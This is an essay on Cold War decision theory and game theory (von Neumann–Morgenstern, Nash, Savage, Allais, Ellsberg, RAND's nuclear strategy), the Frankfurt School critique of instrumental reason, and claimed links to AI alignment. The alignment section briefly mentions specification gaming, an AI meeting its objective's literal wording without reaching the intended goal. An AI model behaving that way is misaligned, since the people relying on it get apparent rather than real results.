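# Cold War rationality, AI alignment and the continental critique of instrumental reason

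## The two traditions and the claim that links them

Cold War rationality is historians' name for a formal, rule-based and optimizing idea of reason that researchers in the United States developed between about 1945 and the early 1980s. These mathematicians, economists, psychologists and strategists, many of them funded by the military, wanted a definition of rational choice exact enough for a machine to follow. Over roughly the same period, philosophers in the continental European tradition, above all the German group known as the Frankfurt School, attacked instrumental reason, which looks for efficient means and takes the ends as given. Arguments about artificial intelligence now bring the two traditions together. Some people who study the dangers of advanced AI rely on theorems from the American work, and some of their critics use the vocabulary of the Frankfurt School.

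### Cold War rationality

*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (Erickson, Klein, Daston and colleagues, 2013) defines Cold War rationality by one assumption that its makers shared and rarely examined: a finite, well-defined set of rules can capture whatever rationality is, and can be applied without judgment. *The historical contingency of rationality* (van Dongen, 2014) describes the rules as meant to be independent of person and context, so that one theory could cover a business firm, a chess player, a parent and a nuclear superpower. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, which lists the historians' working group, dates Cold War rationality from the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 and describes it as losing its appeal from the mid-1970s, after détente and the American defeat in Vietnam. The fields included game theory, nuclear strategy, Bayesian decision theory,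 rational choice theory, experimental social psychology, operations research (the use of mathematics to improve existing military or industrial operations) and systems analysis (the comparison of whole future weapon systems or policies by cost and effectiveness). Military security concerns drove much of this work, according to the recent histories that *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* (Amadae, 2018) draws on. The main institutions were the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica, California, the Cowles Commission for research in economics, and the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences.

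In 1952 the RAND mathematician Merrill Flood tried game theory on his three teenage children. He offered them an attractive babysitting job by reverse auction, in which the lowest bid wins, and allowed them to form coalitions so that all three could benefit. After a week they still had no agreement, and the job went for ninety cents. The bid was grossly irrational according to the payoff table Flood then calculated, and he compared the size of the children's mistake with the mistakes of warring nations that cannot compromise. Flood by then doubted that game theory applied to much beyond parlor games, but he still believed that rationality consisted of rules and that his children had broken them.

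The people involved disagreed about much else. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of cognitive science, wanted to model "bounded" rationality with rules of thumb, which put him at odds with economists who insisted on optimizing. The economist Thomas Schelling thought zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, were poor models of strategy. Even Oskar Morgenstern, co-founder of game theory, wondered whether cooperation might be more natural than conflict. Anyone who traces a later idea to "Cold War rationality" therefore has to say which part of it they mean.

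### Instrumental reason

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) sorted social action partly by the kind of reason behind it. A person acts with purposive rationality when she uses her expectations about how things and other people will behave to reach ends she has calculated. She acts with value rationality when she does something for its own sake, out of ethical, religious or aesthetic conviction, whatever its chances of success.

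A parent who wants a child to get a better mark in mathematics might compare tutors by hourly price, by how much earlier pupils improved and by the chance that the child gives up after a month, and then pick the best value. This is a sensible use of purposive rationality, but the parent never considers whether the mark is worth a year of the child's afternoons.

Max Horkheimer (1895–1973), who directed the Frankfurt School's Institute of Social Research and took it into exile in America, thought that people had come to treat this kind of reasoning as the whole of reason. In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer (1947) called it subjective reason and described it as an ability to calculate probabilities and so "to coordinate the right means with a given end". He contrasted it with objective reason, an older view that he found in Plato, Aristotle, the scholastics and the German idealists. On this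 view, the world has a rational order, which reason can use to judge what is worth wanting. Subjective reason can compare two aims only as means to a third. The parent wants the mark for a place at a better school, and the school for a salary, but these reasons never reach an end that reason itself endorses.

Horkheimer drew a political conclusion from this. People still hold justice, equality and tolerance as aims, but no rational authority remains that could confirm them, so a powerful group that would gain from a dictatorship has no reason to hold back except the risk to its own interests. He partly blamed Weber, complaining in a footnote that Weber's theory contained no kind of rationality by which a person could tell one end from another. Weber's value rationality does not solve this problem, because it describes devotion to a value without giving a reason to prefer that value to its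 rivals. Still, Horkheimer's argument is mostly about what we lose if reason cannot judge ends, which is far from proving that it can.

In *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), Horkheimer and the philosopher Theodor W. Adorno, a fellow exile, made the larger claim that enlightened reason, which promised to free people, turns into domination. Human beings reasoned about nature to stop fearing it and to control it. Control depends on calculation, so enlightenment made people suspicious of anything that did not fit what the book's opening essay, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, calls "the standard of calculability and utility". Calculation leaves out whatever makes a thing particular. A laboratory rabbit, for example, counts as a specimen, and another rabbit would do as well. Markets and factories treat people the same way, and people must then suppress their own wishes to fit.

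The essay's main illustration comes from the *Odyssey*. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens and survive. He plugs his rowers' ears with wax, so that they can only row, and has them tie him to the mast, so that he can hear the song but cannot act on it. The plan works, but it leaves nobody on the ship free. Horkheimer and Adorno saw the rowers as modern workers and Odysseus as the property owner, whose mastery requires self-denial.

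Horkheimer and Adorno did not want to give up reason. In the preface to *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, they treat freedom in society as inseparable from enlightened thinking and promise groundwork for a "positive concept of enlightenment". Feenberg (2013), in *The Mediation is the Message*, accordingly distinguishes their project, a rational critique of rationality, from the Romantic kind of critique that retreats from modern life altogether. It is doubtful that their critique left them enough reason to carry out this project. The best-known objection comes from Jürgen Habermas, a later member of the Frankfurt School, who argued that such a sweeping critique leaves reason no way to criticize society, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer* reports.

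The historians and the Frankfurt School were also concerned with slightly different things. Erickson and colleagues describe a form of reasoning, rules that anyone or any machine could apply, while Horkheimer describes a task, the search for means. A shrewd diplomat can serve a fixed end through experience and tact, without an algorithm, and a person can follow a strict rule against lying without treating it as a means to anything. Horkheimer and Adorno connected the two ideas by equating formal thinking with the drive to make nature calculable, and calculability with usefulness, a step that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies as questionable. An agent that maximizes expected utility (the value of each possible outcome times its probability, summed over the outcomes of an act) fits both descriptions, because it follows a formal rule that takes its preferences as given.

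### AI alignment, the rationalists and effective altruism

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) treats it as an engineering problem. It lists specification gaming as one of the current difficulties, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its objective without achieving the intended goal.

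The rationalist community is the network around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, the web forum LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality. It formed around essays that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009. According to Ara's *Will AI lead us to extinction*, he had begun to fear before writing them that superintelligent machines would be hard to control and that his fellow enthusiasts were not thinking rigorously enough.

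Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or time, often by comparing expected values. Many of its members are drawn to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices, and this leads them to worry that AI could end human history.

### The claim, and what would count as evidence

People in and around these circles produced much of AI risk theory, the body of argument that advanced AI could bring about a catastrophe and that alignment research might prevent it. The claim that links it to the older history has two parts:

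- AI risk theory descends from Cold War rationality.
- The continental critics of Cold War rationality had therefore already criticized AI risk theory, decades before it existed.

The critics' argument from descent is weaker than it looks. An objection to maximizing expected utility applies to anyone who does it, wherever they learned it, so the critics could be right about AI risk theory even if it did not descend from Cold War rationality. Descent alone also doesn't show that the objection applies. A theorem that nuclear planners once used may be sound, so critics have to show that AI risk theory inherited the feature they object to.

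Documented descent is a link that a shared theorem, text, person, institution or grant can establish. Historians show it with their usual evidence, such as a citation, a career or a payment. The case for descent is strongest when the later work uses the earlier one as a premise and would have to change without it.

Expected utility theory is at least one strong case of alignment research inheriting ideas from Cold War rationality. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and later the statistician Leonard Savage, proved that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms must act as if it maximized expected utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces how Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro used these results as "coherence theorems" about rational agents in general, and finds that alignment researchers have traditionally expected advanced AI to behave like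 such an agent. The paper argues for moving beyond expected utility as the standard of rationality, so the inheritance also has critics within the field.

Ideas can also be passed down through texts. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, adapts the 44-rung escalation ladder that the RAND strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965 into a scale of 30 options. It takes its treatment of signals and commitment from Schelling. The paper acknowledges this debt, but the debt is limited to the design of one simulation.

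Other borrowings are harder to trace to the Cold War. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) observes that alignment researchers took core principles from economic game theory when they recast their problem as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from their behavior. By then game theory had long been an ordinary part of economics, so the borrowing links the two traditions indirectly but is weak evidence that alignment research inherited anything specific to the Cold War.

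Resemblance is likeness without such a trail. To establish it, one has to show that the two ideas play the same role in both places and that the likeness is specific enough to be worth noting. Asterisk's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* quotes the historian David Hounshell, who described RAND's aim as "nothing short of the salvation of the human race". Ara recalls that Yudkowsky once posted online, "I think I can save the world". The similarity is striking but establishes very little, since missionaries and revolutionaries have said the same. *The Concept of Enlightenment* has a line about thought as an automatic process that copies the machine until the machine can replace it. The passage is about Galileo's mathematical picture of nature and about positivism, though today the line reads like a forecast of AI.

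The Cold War rationalists liked to claim as ancestors earlier thinkers whom they only resembled. In December 1971 Morgenstern wrote to a colleague in Princeton's philosophy department to ask for the source of a passage in which Leibniz imagines settling disputes with the words "Let us calculate". Erickson and colleagues argue that such forerunners form a lineage only in retrospect. Daniel Bernoulli worked on utility in the eighteenth century, but for him it had little to do with mechanical calculation. Charles Babbage concluded from his calculating engine that computation takes little or no intelligence, which is nearly the opposite of the view the Cold War rationalists wanted to find in him.

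A claim of descent also has to compete with other accounts of the field's origins. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Whose Safety?* (2026) follows Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the movement to a second wave of eugenics through transhumanism and related ideologies, including rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *TASRA* (2023) goes back through the computer scientists Alan Turing in 1951, Norbert Wiener in 1960 and I. J. Good in 1966. These accounts can all be partly true, because the field may have drawn its mathematics, its fears and its members from different sources, and each of those links needs its own evidence.

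The part of the claim about the critics has a timing problem. Horkheimer and Adorno dated their preface May 1944, before the Cold War, and wrote about positivism, fascism and the American culture industry. They supplied the concepts, but Herbert Marcuse and Habermas made the direct attacks on RAND's methods and on decision theory in the 1960s, and these later arguments would have to fit AI risk theory.

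It is also unclear which side AI risk theory is on. Wiener worried about whether "the purpose put into the machine" would match what people want, and a machine that pursues a badly chosen end with great efficiency is very close to Horkheimer's picture of subjective reason. Alignment researchers and critical theorists share this fear but differ on the remedy. Alignment, as usually defined, concerns whether the system serves the intended goal, while Horkheimer would have asked whether the goal itself was reasonable.

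## The axioms of rational choice and the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1944–1961

Von Neumann and Morgenstern developed the expected utility theorem as groundwork for a theory of games. They wanted to work out how a rational player should act when the result depends partly on chance and partly on other people. Their method averaged over possible results, so they needed a number for how much a player wants each one. They could not simply use sums of money, because a sensible person may refuse an even chance of winning or losing $10,000. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) set out conditions under which the numbers can be derived from a person's own choices, and the second edition of 1947 added the proof.

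### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms

The theory is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes with a stated probability, and a certain outcome is a lottery with probability 1. In their modern textbook form, the axioms are as follows, for any lotteries A, B and C:

- Completeness: the agent prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and the same holds for indifference.
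- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance p of A to the same chance p of B, as long as she gets C otherwise in both cases.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern left the independence axiom implicit in the way they combined lotteries. Economists such as Jacob Marschak and Paul Samuelson identified it as a separate axiom around 1950.

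An agent satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u, an assignment of numbers to outcomes, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. If a lottery gives outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected utility is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the theorem gives no way to add one person's utility to another's or to say which of two people wants something more.

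The agent's preferences come first and the utility numbers only represent them, so she does not have to calculate anything. The axioms also put no limit on what she wants. A person who wants to feed the hungry and a person who wants to collect umbrellas can both satisfy them.

To measure someone's utility for $400, we can set u($0) = 0 and u($1,000) = 1 and offer her a choice between $400 for certain and a lottery that pays $1,000 with probability p and nothing otherwise. We then vary p until she is indifferent. If this happens at p = 0.6, then u($400) = 0.6. Suppose the same procedure gives u($200) = 0.35. From these two utilities, the theory predicts that she will prefer $200 for certain to an even chance of $400 or nothing. The gamble also pays $200 on average, but its expected utility is only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

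Roth's *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (1993) describes a 1951 laboratory experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people simple gambles for real money. They drew a utility curve for each person from the gambles he accepted, then used it to predict his choices among more complicated ones. They judged the predictions "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct". In 1954 Kenneth May elicited intransitive preferences even in choices without uncertainty, which violated transitivity, one of the most basic axioms.

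### Minimax and Nash equilibrium

In a two-person zero-sum game, one number is enough to describe each result. In the game below, Row picks a row and Column picks a column at the same time. The numbers are Row's gains and Column's losses.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 1 |
| Bottom | 2 | 3 |

If Row plays Top, she may get only 1, while Bottom guarantees her at least 2. Column may lose 4 by playing Left but no more than 3 by playing Right. This leaves a gap between the 2 Row can secure and the 3 Column may still lose. A player who guesses the other's choice can also exploit it.

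Von Neumann had solved this problem in 1928 by letting the players randomize. If Row plays Top a quarter of the time and Bottom three quarters of the time, she averages 2.5 against Left (4 × ¼ + 2 × ¾) and also 2.5 against Right (1 × ¼ + 3 × ¾). If Column plays Left and Right equally often, Row cannot average more than 2.5. The highest average Row can guarantee herself now equals the lowest average to which Column can limit her. Von Neumann proved that these two amounts are equal in every finite two-person zero-sum game, a result known as the minimax theorem. The argument works only if players judge a gamble by its average payoff, which they do when payoffs are measured in von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

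RAND soon had a textbook on the subject, McKinsey's *Introduction to the Theory of Games* (1952). McKinsey asked how each agent should maximize his expectation of gain, and applied the theory to chess, bridge and poker as well as to economics, statistics and military strategy.

Most conflicts are not zero-sum, because the parties also have interests in common. For non-zero-sum games and games with more than two players, von Neumann and Morgenstern mainly studied the coalitions that players might form and how they might divide the proceeds. In 1950 John Nash, then a doctoral student at Princeton, analyzed such games without assuming any coalitions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own strategy. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if players may randomize.

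Nash called his games non-cooperative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines a non-cooperative game as one in which the players cannot make binding agreements. They may like each other and exchange promises, but nobody will enforce them. An agreement can then last only if each player wants to keep it when the others do, which is what an equilibrium requires.

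In two-person zero-sum games, the minimax strategies are also the Nash equilibria, so an equilibrium strategy protects a player against any opponent. In other games, an equilibrium strategy is best only if the other players also play their equilibrium strategies. Such a game may have several equilibria, and the players may dislike all of them.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The police hold two accomplices in separate cells, and each must decide whether to confess. Amadae (2015), in *Prisoners of Reason*, uses these sentences:

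| | Your partner stays silent | Your partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| You stay silent | 1 year each | 10 years for you, none for your partner |
| You confess | None for you, 10 years for your partner | 5 years each |

If your partner stays silent, you go free by confessing and serve a year by staying silent. If your partner confesses, you serve five years by confessing and ten by staying silent. You do better by confessing either way, so confessing is the dominant strategy. Your partner can reason the same way, so you both confess and serve five years each, although you would each have served only one if you had both stayed silent. Mutual confession is also the game's only Nash equilibrium.

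In the general form, cooperating means staying silent and defecting means confessing. Each player's payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. The sizes of the gaps between these payoffs do not affect the argument, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each player needs to know only his own payoffs. The players do not have to be selfish either, because people who separately pursue any goals, including generous ones, can all end up with less of what they wanted.

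Amadae compares the dominance argument with four other ways a prisoner might think. A commando stays silent out of honor. A second prisoner would stay silent if he could be sure of his partner, but confesses out of fear. A third, thinking as a member of a team, sees that the pair do best by staying silent and does his part. A fourth reasons that two rational people in the same position must choose alike, so both should choose silence. Most game theorists endorse only the dominance argument, and Amadae concludes that their theory cannot accommodate motives such as commitment and principle.

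The usual answer is that the payoffs should already include everything a player cares about. If the commando would rather serve ten years than betray a comrade, the table does not show his preferences and he is in a different game. The same goes for the fearful prisoner, who would rather serve a year with his partner than go free at his partner's expense. This answer is harder to apply to the team member, because he can accept every number in the table and still ask what the two of them should do. In the theory, each player asks only what he should do himself.

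### Flood and Dresher's hundred plays

Albert Tucker, Nash's supervisor, invented the prison story to explain the game to an audience of Stanford psychologists. The game itself came from RAND. In January 1950, two years before the babysitting auction, Flood and his colleague Melvin Dresher had two people play it a hundred times in a row. They wanted a hard test for Nash's idea and chose a game in which equilibrium play earns the players much less than cooperation. The players were Armen Alchian, an economist at UCLA, and John Williams, a mathematician at RAND. They could communicate only through their moves. The payoffs were in pennies, with Alchian's listed first:

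| | Williams defects | Williams cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | −1, 2 | ½, 1 |
| Alchian defects | 0, ½ | 1, −1 |

Defection was the dominant strategy for both men. A hundred rounds of mutual defection would have earned Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents, while a hundred rounds of cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. Roth reports that they actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents.

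Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reports that Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times. Together with the earnings, these totals imply that both men cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14. Alchian defected alone in 18 rounds and Williams in 8.

Both men wrote comments as they played. Alchian at first expected mutual defection, while Williams saw early that cooperation would pay. After about ten rounds they mostly cooperated, but Alchian resented that cooperation paid Williams twice as much, and he regularly defected to even out their winnings. Williams punished him on the next move and wrote "The stinker" and "He can't stand success." They cooperated without a break from round 83 to round 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

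Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the hypothesis that people tend to play Nash equilibria. They preferred a rule of splitting the difference. Flood described the rule in *Some Experimental Games* (1958), a report on six experiments, as a way to settle bargains such as the sale of a used car.

Nash objected that the design had Alchian and Williams playing one large game with many moves, in which each could respond to what the other had done. Strictly speaking, the equilibrium of that large game is still to defect throughout. Both players should defect in round 100, because no punishment can follow. Their choices in round 99 therefore can't affect what happens in round 100, so they should defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But Nash thought a hundred rounds were too many for anyone to reason through. He expected people to play as though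 the game had no fixed end, and in such a game cooperation can be an equilibrium.

Nash described the strategy that makes this possible, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability d. If Alchian defects, he gains an extra half-penny in that round but loses half a penny in every later round, so cooperation pays for him if d is at least 1/2. Williams gains a penny by defecting and loses half a penny in every later round, so he needs d to be at least 2/3. If d is at least 2/3, then, neither man has a reason to defect first.

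Nash suggested testing equilibrium play in a single round by rotating the opponents and telling nobody what the others had chosen until all the trials were over. Flood and Dresher printed his comments and said that they would not change their interpretation. Nash was right that their design could not separate a preference for fairness from calculation about future rounds. The defections at the end favor his reading, though he had seen the results before he offered it. The quarrel over Williams's larger share suggests that fairness mattered too. Nash was struck by how much money the two players had wasted and remarked that one would have thought them more rational.

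One pair of players could not settle the matter, and further experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma soon produced conflicting results. Some found little cooperation even when the same people played repeatedly. In *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, another RAND paper, Lave (1960) found more cooperation and attributed the disagreement to differences in method between economists and psychologists.

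### Arrow's theorem

Game theorists often treat a country as a single player, which raises the question of whether a country has preferences at all. At RAND in the late 1940s, the philosopher Olaf Helmer put this problem to a young economist, Kenneth Arrow, who worked it into *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). Arrow looked for a rule that would turn any set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive ranking for the group. In the version now standard, the rule must also meet three conditions. If everyone prefers x to y, the group must too. The group's ranking of x and y must depend only on how individuals rank those two. And there must be no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail. Arrow proved that no rule can meet all these requirements when a finite group of two or more people ranks three or more options. Majority voting, for example, can fail to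 give a transitive ranking. If Ann ranks the options x, y, z, Bob ranks them y, z, x and Carol ranks them z, x, y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. A country may therefore have no utility function even if all its citizens are rational.

### Savage and probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities, like those of a roulette wheel, but the probabilities in most decisions are unknown. The economist Frank Knight had distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty, and he counted unique events and momentous, once-and-for-all decisions as uncertainty. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage set out to remove the distinction by deriving a person's probabilities from her choices, an idea the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched in 1926.

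The method is to ask a person which of two events she would rather stake a prize on. Suppose she can choose between $100 if a new bridge opens on time and $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls whose colors she can check. If she is indifferent when the urn contains 30 red balls, her probability that the bridge will open on time is 0.3, even if there is no record of similar bridges.

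These answers give probabilities only if they fit together in the way Savage's postulates specify. Ellsberg (1961) singles out a few of these postulates in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. The person must have a complete and transitive ranking of possible acts. Her choice of which event to bet on must not change with the size of the prize. She must reject an act if another is at least as good in every case and better in some. The sure-thing principle, which is central to the theory, requires that if two acts have the same result in some event, that result should make no difference to her choice between them. If she would choose the first act knowing that the event will not happen, and does not care which act she has if it does, she can choose the first without finding out whether the event will happen.

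Savage proved that a person who satisfies all his postulates acts as if she had a utility function and a single set of probabilities, and maximized expected utility. The theory therefore applies to any decision, even an unprecedented one. But the probabilities are her own, and the postulates require only that they be consistent, so two people with the same evidence can disagree widely and both be rational by Savage's standard.

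### Allais's choices

The French economist Maurice Allais attacked the theory in 1953 with two hypothetical choices. In the first, A gives 100 million francs for certain, while B gives a 10 percent chance of 500 million, an 89 percent chance of 100 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. In the second, C gives an 11 percent chance of 100 million and D gives a 10 percent chance of 500 million; otherwise, both give nothing. Many people prefer A to B and D to C.

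No utility function allows this. The conflict is easiest to see if we imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize in A as in B, and the same prize in C as in D, so by the independence axiom they should not affect either choice. On the first eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. Someone who prefers A to B must therefore also prefer C to D.

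Savage admitted in his book that he had at first chosen A and D. When he arranged the prizes by ticket number, he changed his mind about D and concluded that he had corrected an error. His response became the standard defense of the axioms, which holds that they are norms for reasoning, like the rules of arithmetic, and that people breaking them is no more an objection than people making mistakes in addition. Allais did not accept this, and proposed that experiments could help define rational behavior. Roth notes that later experimenters found the same pattern when people made real choices for much smaller sums.

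### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND, criticized the defense of the axioms as norms. According to *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox* (Zappia, 2015), he first presented this criticism to fellow decision theorists at RAND and Harvard.

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. You draw one ball at random, and the table gives your winnings.

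| | Red (30) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg found that people very often prefer I to II and IV to III. Let r, b and y be their probabilities for red, black and yellow, with a utility of 1 for $100 and 0 for nothing. Preferring I to II requires r > b. Preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, so b > r. No probabilities satisfy both, whatever the size of the prize. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because I and II pay the same if yellow is drawn, as do III and IV.

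I and IV are attractive because you know your chances of winning, one in three and two in three, whereas with II and III you don't. Ellsberg used the word "ambiguity" for cases like these, where information about the odds is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. To test how much people would give up to avoid it, he used a separate pair of urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people preferred to bet on the known urn whichever color they were given, and many still did when it held only 49 balls of that color.

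Ellsberg also showed that this behavior can follow a definite rule. For each act, the chooser calculates the expected utility using their best estimate of the odds, and then using the worst odds they consider reasonable. They take a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the best estimate the more they trust it. If $100 is worth 6 units of utility, the best estimate is one third for each color, and that estimate gets a weight of 1/4, then acts I to IV score 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4. The chooser therefore prefers I to II and IV to III, which is the common pattern. If a sample from the urn raises their confidence to 3/4, the scores become 2, 1.5, 3.5 and 4, and the preferences weaken. At full confidence, the rule is the same as ordinary expected utility.

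A defender of Savage will object that this caution counts the bad possibilities twice, because the best estimate already includes them. Ellsberg's cautious chooser replies that he knows how little evidence supports his estimate, and would rely on it if only pennies were at stake. Ellsberg saw no obvious reason why such a person would do worse in the long run. Defenders of expected utility would later try to provide a reason with money pumps, series of trades that leave an agent with inconsistent preferences certain to lose.

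Ellsberg then questioned the experts about the urns informally, without running a controlled experiment. Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the axioms, while Marschak broke them cheerfully. Howard Raiffa felt drawn to break them but guilty about it, and suspected that people needed more practice in following them. Others reviewed their choices against the axioms and decided not to change them. Savage was in this group when Ellsberg last tested him on the urns, although he had changed his mind about Allais's gambles. The comparison with arithmetic does not fit such people well, since someone who makes a mistake in addition usually accepts the correction. Ellsberg, who said he was one of them, thought it out of the question to dismiss their behavior as irrational.

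## RAND applies the theory to nuclear war, 1946–1964

RAND grew out of the Air Force's wish to keep the civilian scientists who had advised it during the Second World War. General Henry "Hap" Arnold, the wartime air commander, expected them to return to universities and industry as soon as the fighting stopped. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* describes a lunch at an airfield near San Francisco on October 1, 1945, where he promised $10 million of unspent research money to a civilian group that would study intercontinental warfare. Douglas Aircraft housed the group until May 1948, when RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation. The Air Force remained its main customer, providing 95 percent of its outside funding at the start and 68 percent in 1959, according to Asterisk. RAND spent its profits from these contracts on basic research of its own choosing.

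In 1947 the mathematicians John Williams and Olaf Helmer persuaded RAND to add divisions for economics and social science. Williams, who loved game theory, wanted someone to find out what consumers and governments value so that the mathematicians could use the results in their games. The social scientists he recruited did not share this aim.

### From depth charges to future wars

In the spring of 1941 the physicist P. M. S. Blackett joined British Coastal Command, whose aircraft were attacking German submarines with little success. Crews set their depth charges to explode at 100 feet, because a submarine had on average about two minutes' warning, enough time to dive that far. Blackett and his colleagues saw from combat records that the average was misleading. Once a submarine reached 100 feet, the pilot no longer knew where it was and would almost certainly miss. He could hit the submarines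 he had surprised, which had dived only about 25 feet. Coastal Command changed the setting to 25 feet, and according to American Heritage the results were so good that captured German crews suspected a new explosive.

This was operations research, and Blackett could check his results against the next month's attacks. In systems analysis, RAND's researchers planned for aircraft that would fly years later, in a kind of war nobody had fought, so they had to assume many of the figures that Blackett had taken from records. Their first large study compared 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers to find the best way to bomb the Soviet Union. Asterisk reports that war planners found the study of little use, because the analysts had optimized only damage for a given cost and reached simplistic conclusions.

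### The air-base study

Albert Wohlstetter led the study that made systems analysis famous. It began in the summer of 1951 with questions from the Air Staff, and RAND sped it up the next year at the request of General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff. The problem was where to base the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) between 1956 and 1961. SAC's main bomber, the B-47, could attack targets about 1,750 nautical miles away without refueling, but the Soviet industrial heartland was 3,300 to more than 6,000 miles from bases in the United States.

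Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, compared four systems:

| Wartime operating bases | How the bombers get their range | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overseas, close to the Soviet Union | Short flights | Heavy losses on the ground |
| Overseas, farther back | Longer flights | Extra range is costly, and the bases are still vulnerable |
| United States | Tankers refuel them in the air | The tankers use up most of the budget |
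| United States | They land briefly overseas to refuel | Some exposure during refueling |

Wohlstetter and colleagues mainly compared the systems by how much it would cost to destroy the same set of Soviet targets with each. The cost included tankers, bases, base defenses and the bombers that the Soviets would destroy in the air and on the ground. They also compared how many targets each system could destroy on a fixed budget, which made the differences larger.

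A B-47 force that used tankers to reach 3,600 miles cost three times as much as one operating at its normal range, and one that reached 5,200 miles cost ten times as much. An overseas refueling base added only about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing. If only cost and distance had mattered, the bombers should have operated from as near the Soviet Union as possible.

The Soviets could also reach the overseas bases most easily. Bombers there would have too little warning to escape, and a few atomic bombs could destroy most of them. Bases in the United States were vulnerable too. A surprise strike with 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers if warning was inadequate, but less than 20 percent if crews could fly the planes out in time.

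Wohlstetter and colleagues did not know how many bombs the Soviets would have, so they tried different numbers. Against 30 bombs, the close overseas system was cheaper than refueling in the air, but against 120 it cost about as much. Refueling on the ground was cheapest in both cases and suffered little from the larger attack, because a bomber near enemy territory would spend only two or three hours at a base. In this final comparison, they wanted a system that would hold up if their guess about the enemy was wrong, so they did not assign a probability to each size of attack and take an average, as Savage's theory would suggest.

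General Curtis LeMay, who commanded SAC, resisted the findings. Asterisk reports that Wohlstetter went around him to Defense Secretary Charles Wilson and General Nathan Twining, who accepted the recommendations in full. This account is probably too simple. It describes the advice as keeping the bombers in the United States and omits the overseas refueling bases that the preferred system needed. Wohlstetter later had to assure an Air Force general, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, that he considered overseas bases "indispensable". By April 1954, according to Wohlstetter and colleagues, the Air Force had already adopted refueling bases for some bomber wings and was moving closer to their system. RAND had briefed the Air Staff extensively by then and may have caused some of this change, but the Air Force had earlier planned a similar method for its heavy bombers.

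The solution did not last long. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, warned that the recommended defenses would be useless against intercontinental missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning.

### Schelling on threats

Wohlstetter studied whether the United States could still retaliate after an attack. The economist Thomas Schelling, who also wrote for RAND, asked why anyone would believe that it would retaliate. If the Soviet Union seized a small piece of territory, an American nuclear attack would not undo the loss and would probably provoke a nuclear attack on American cities. The Soviets could work this out in advance and ignore an American threat to retaliate.

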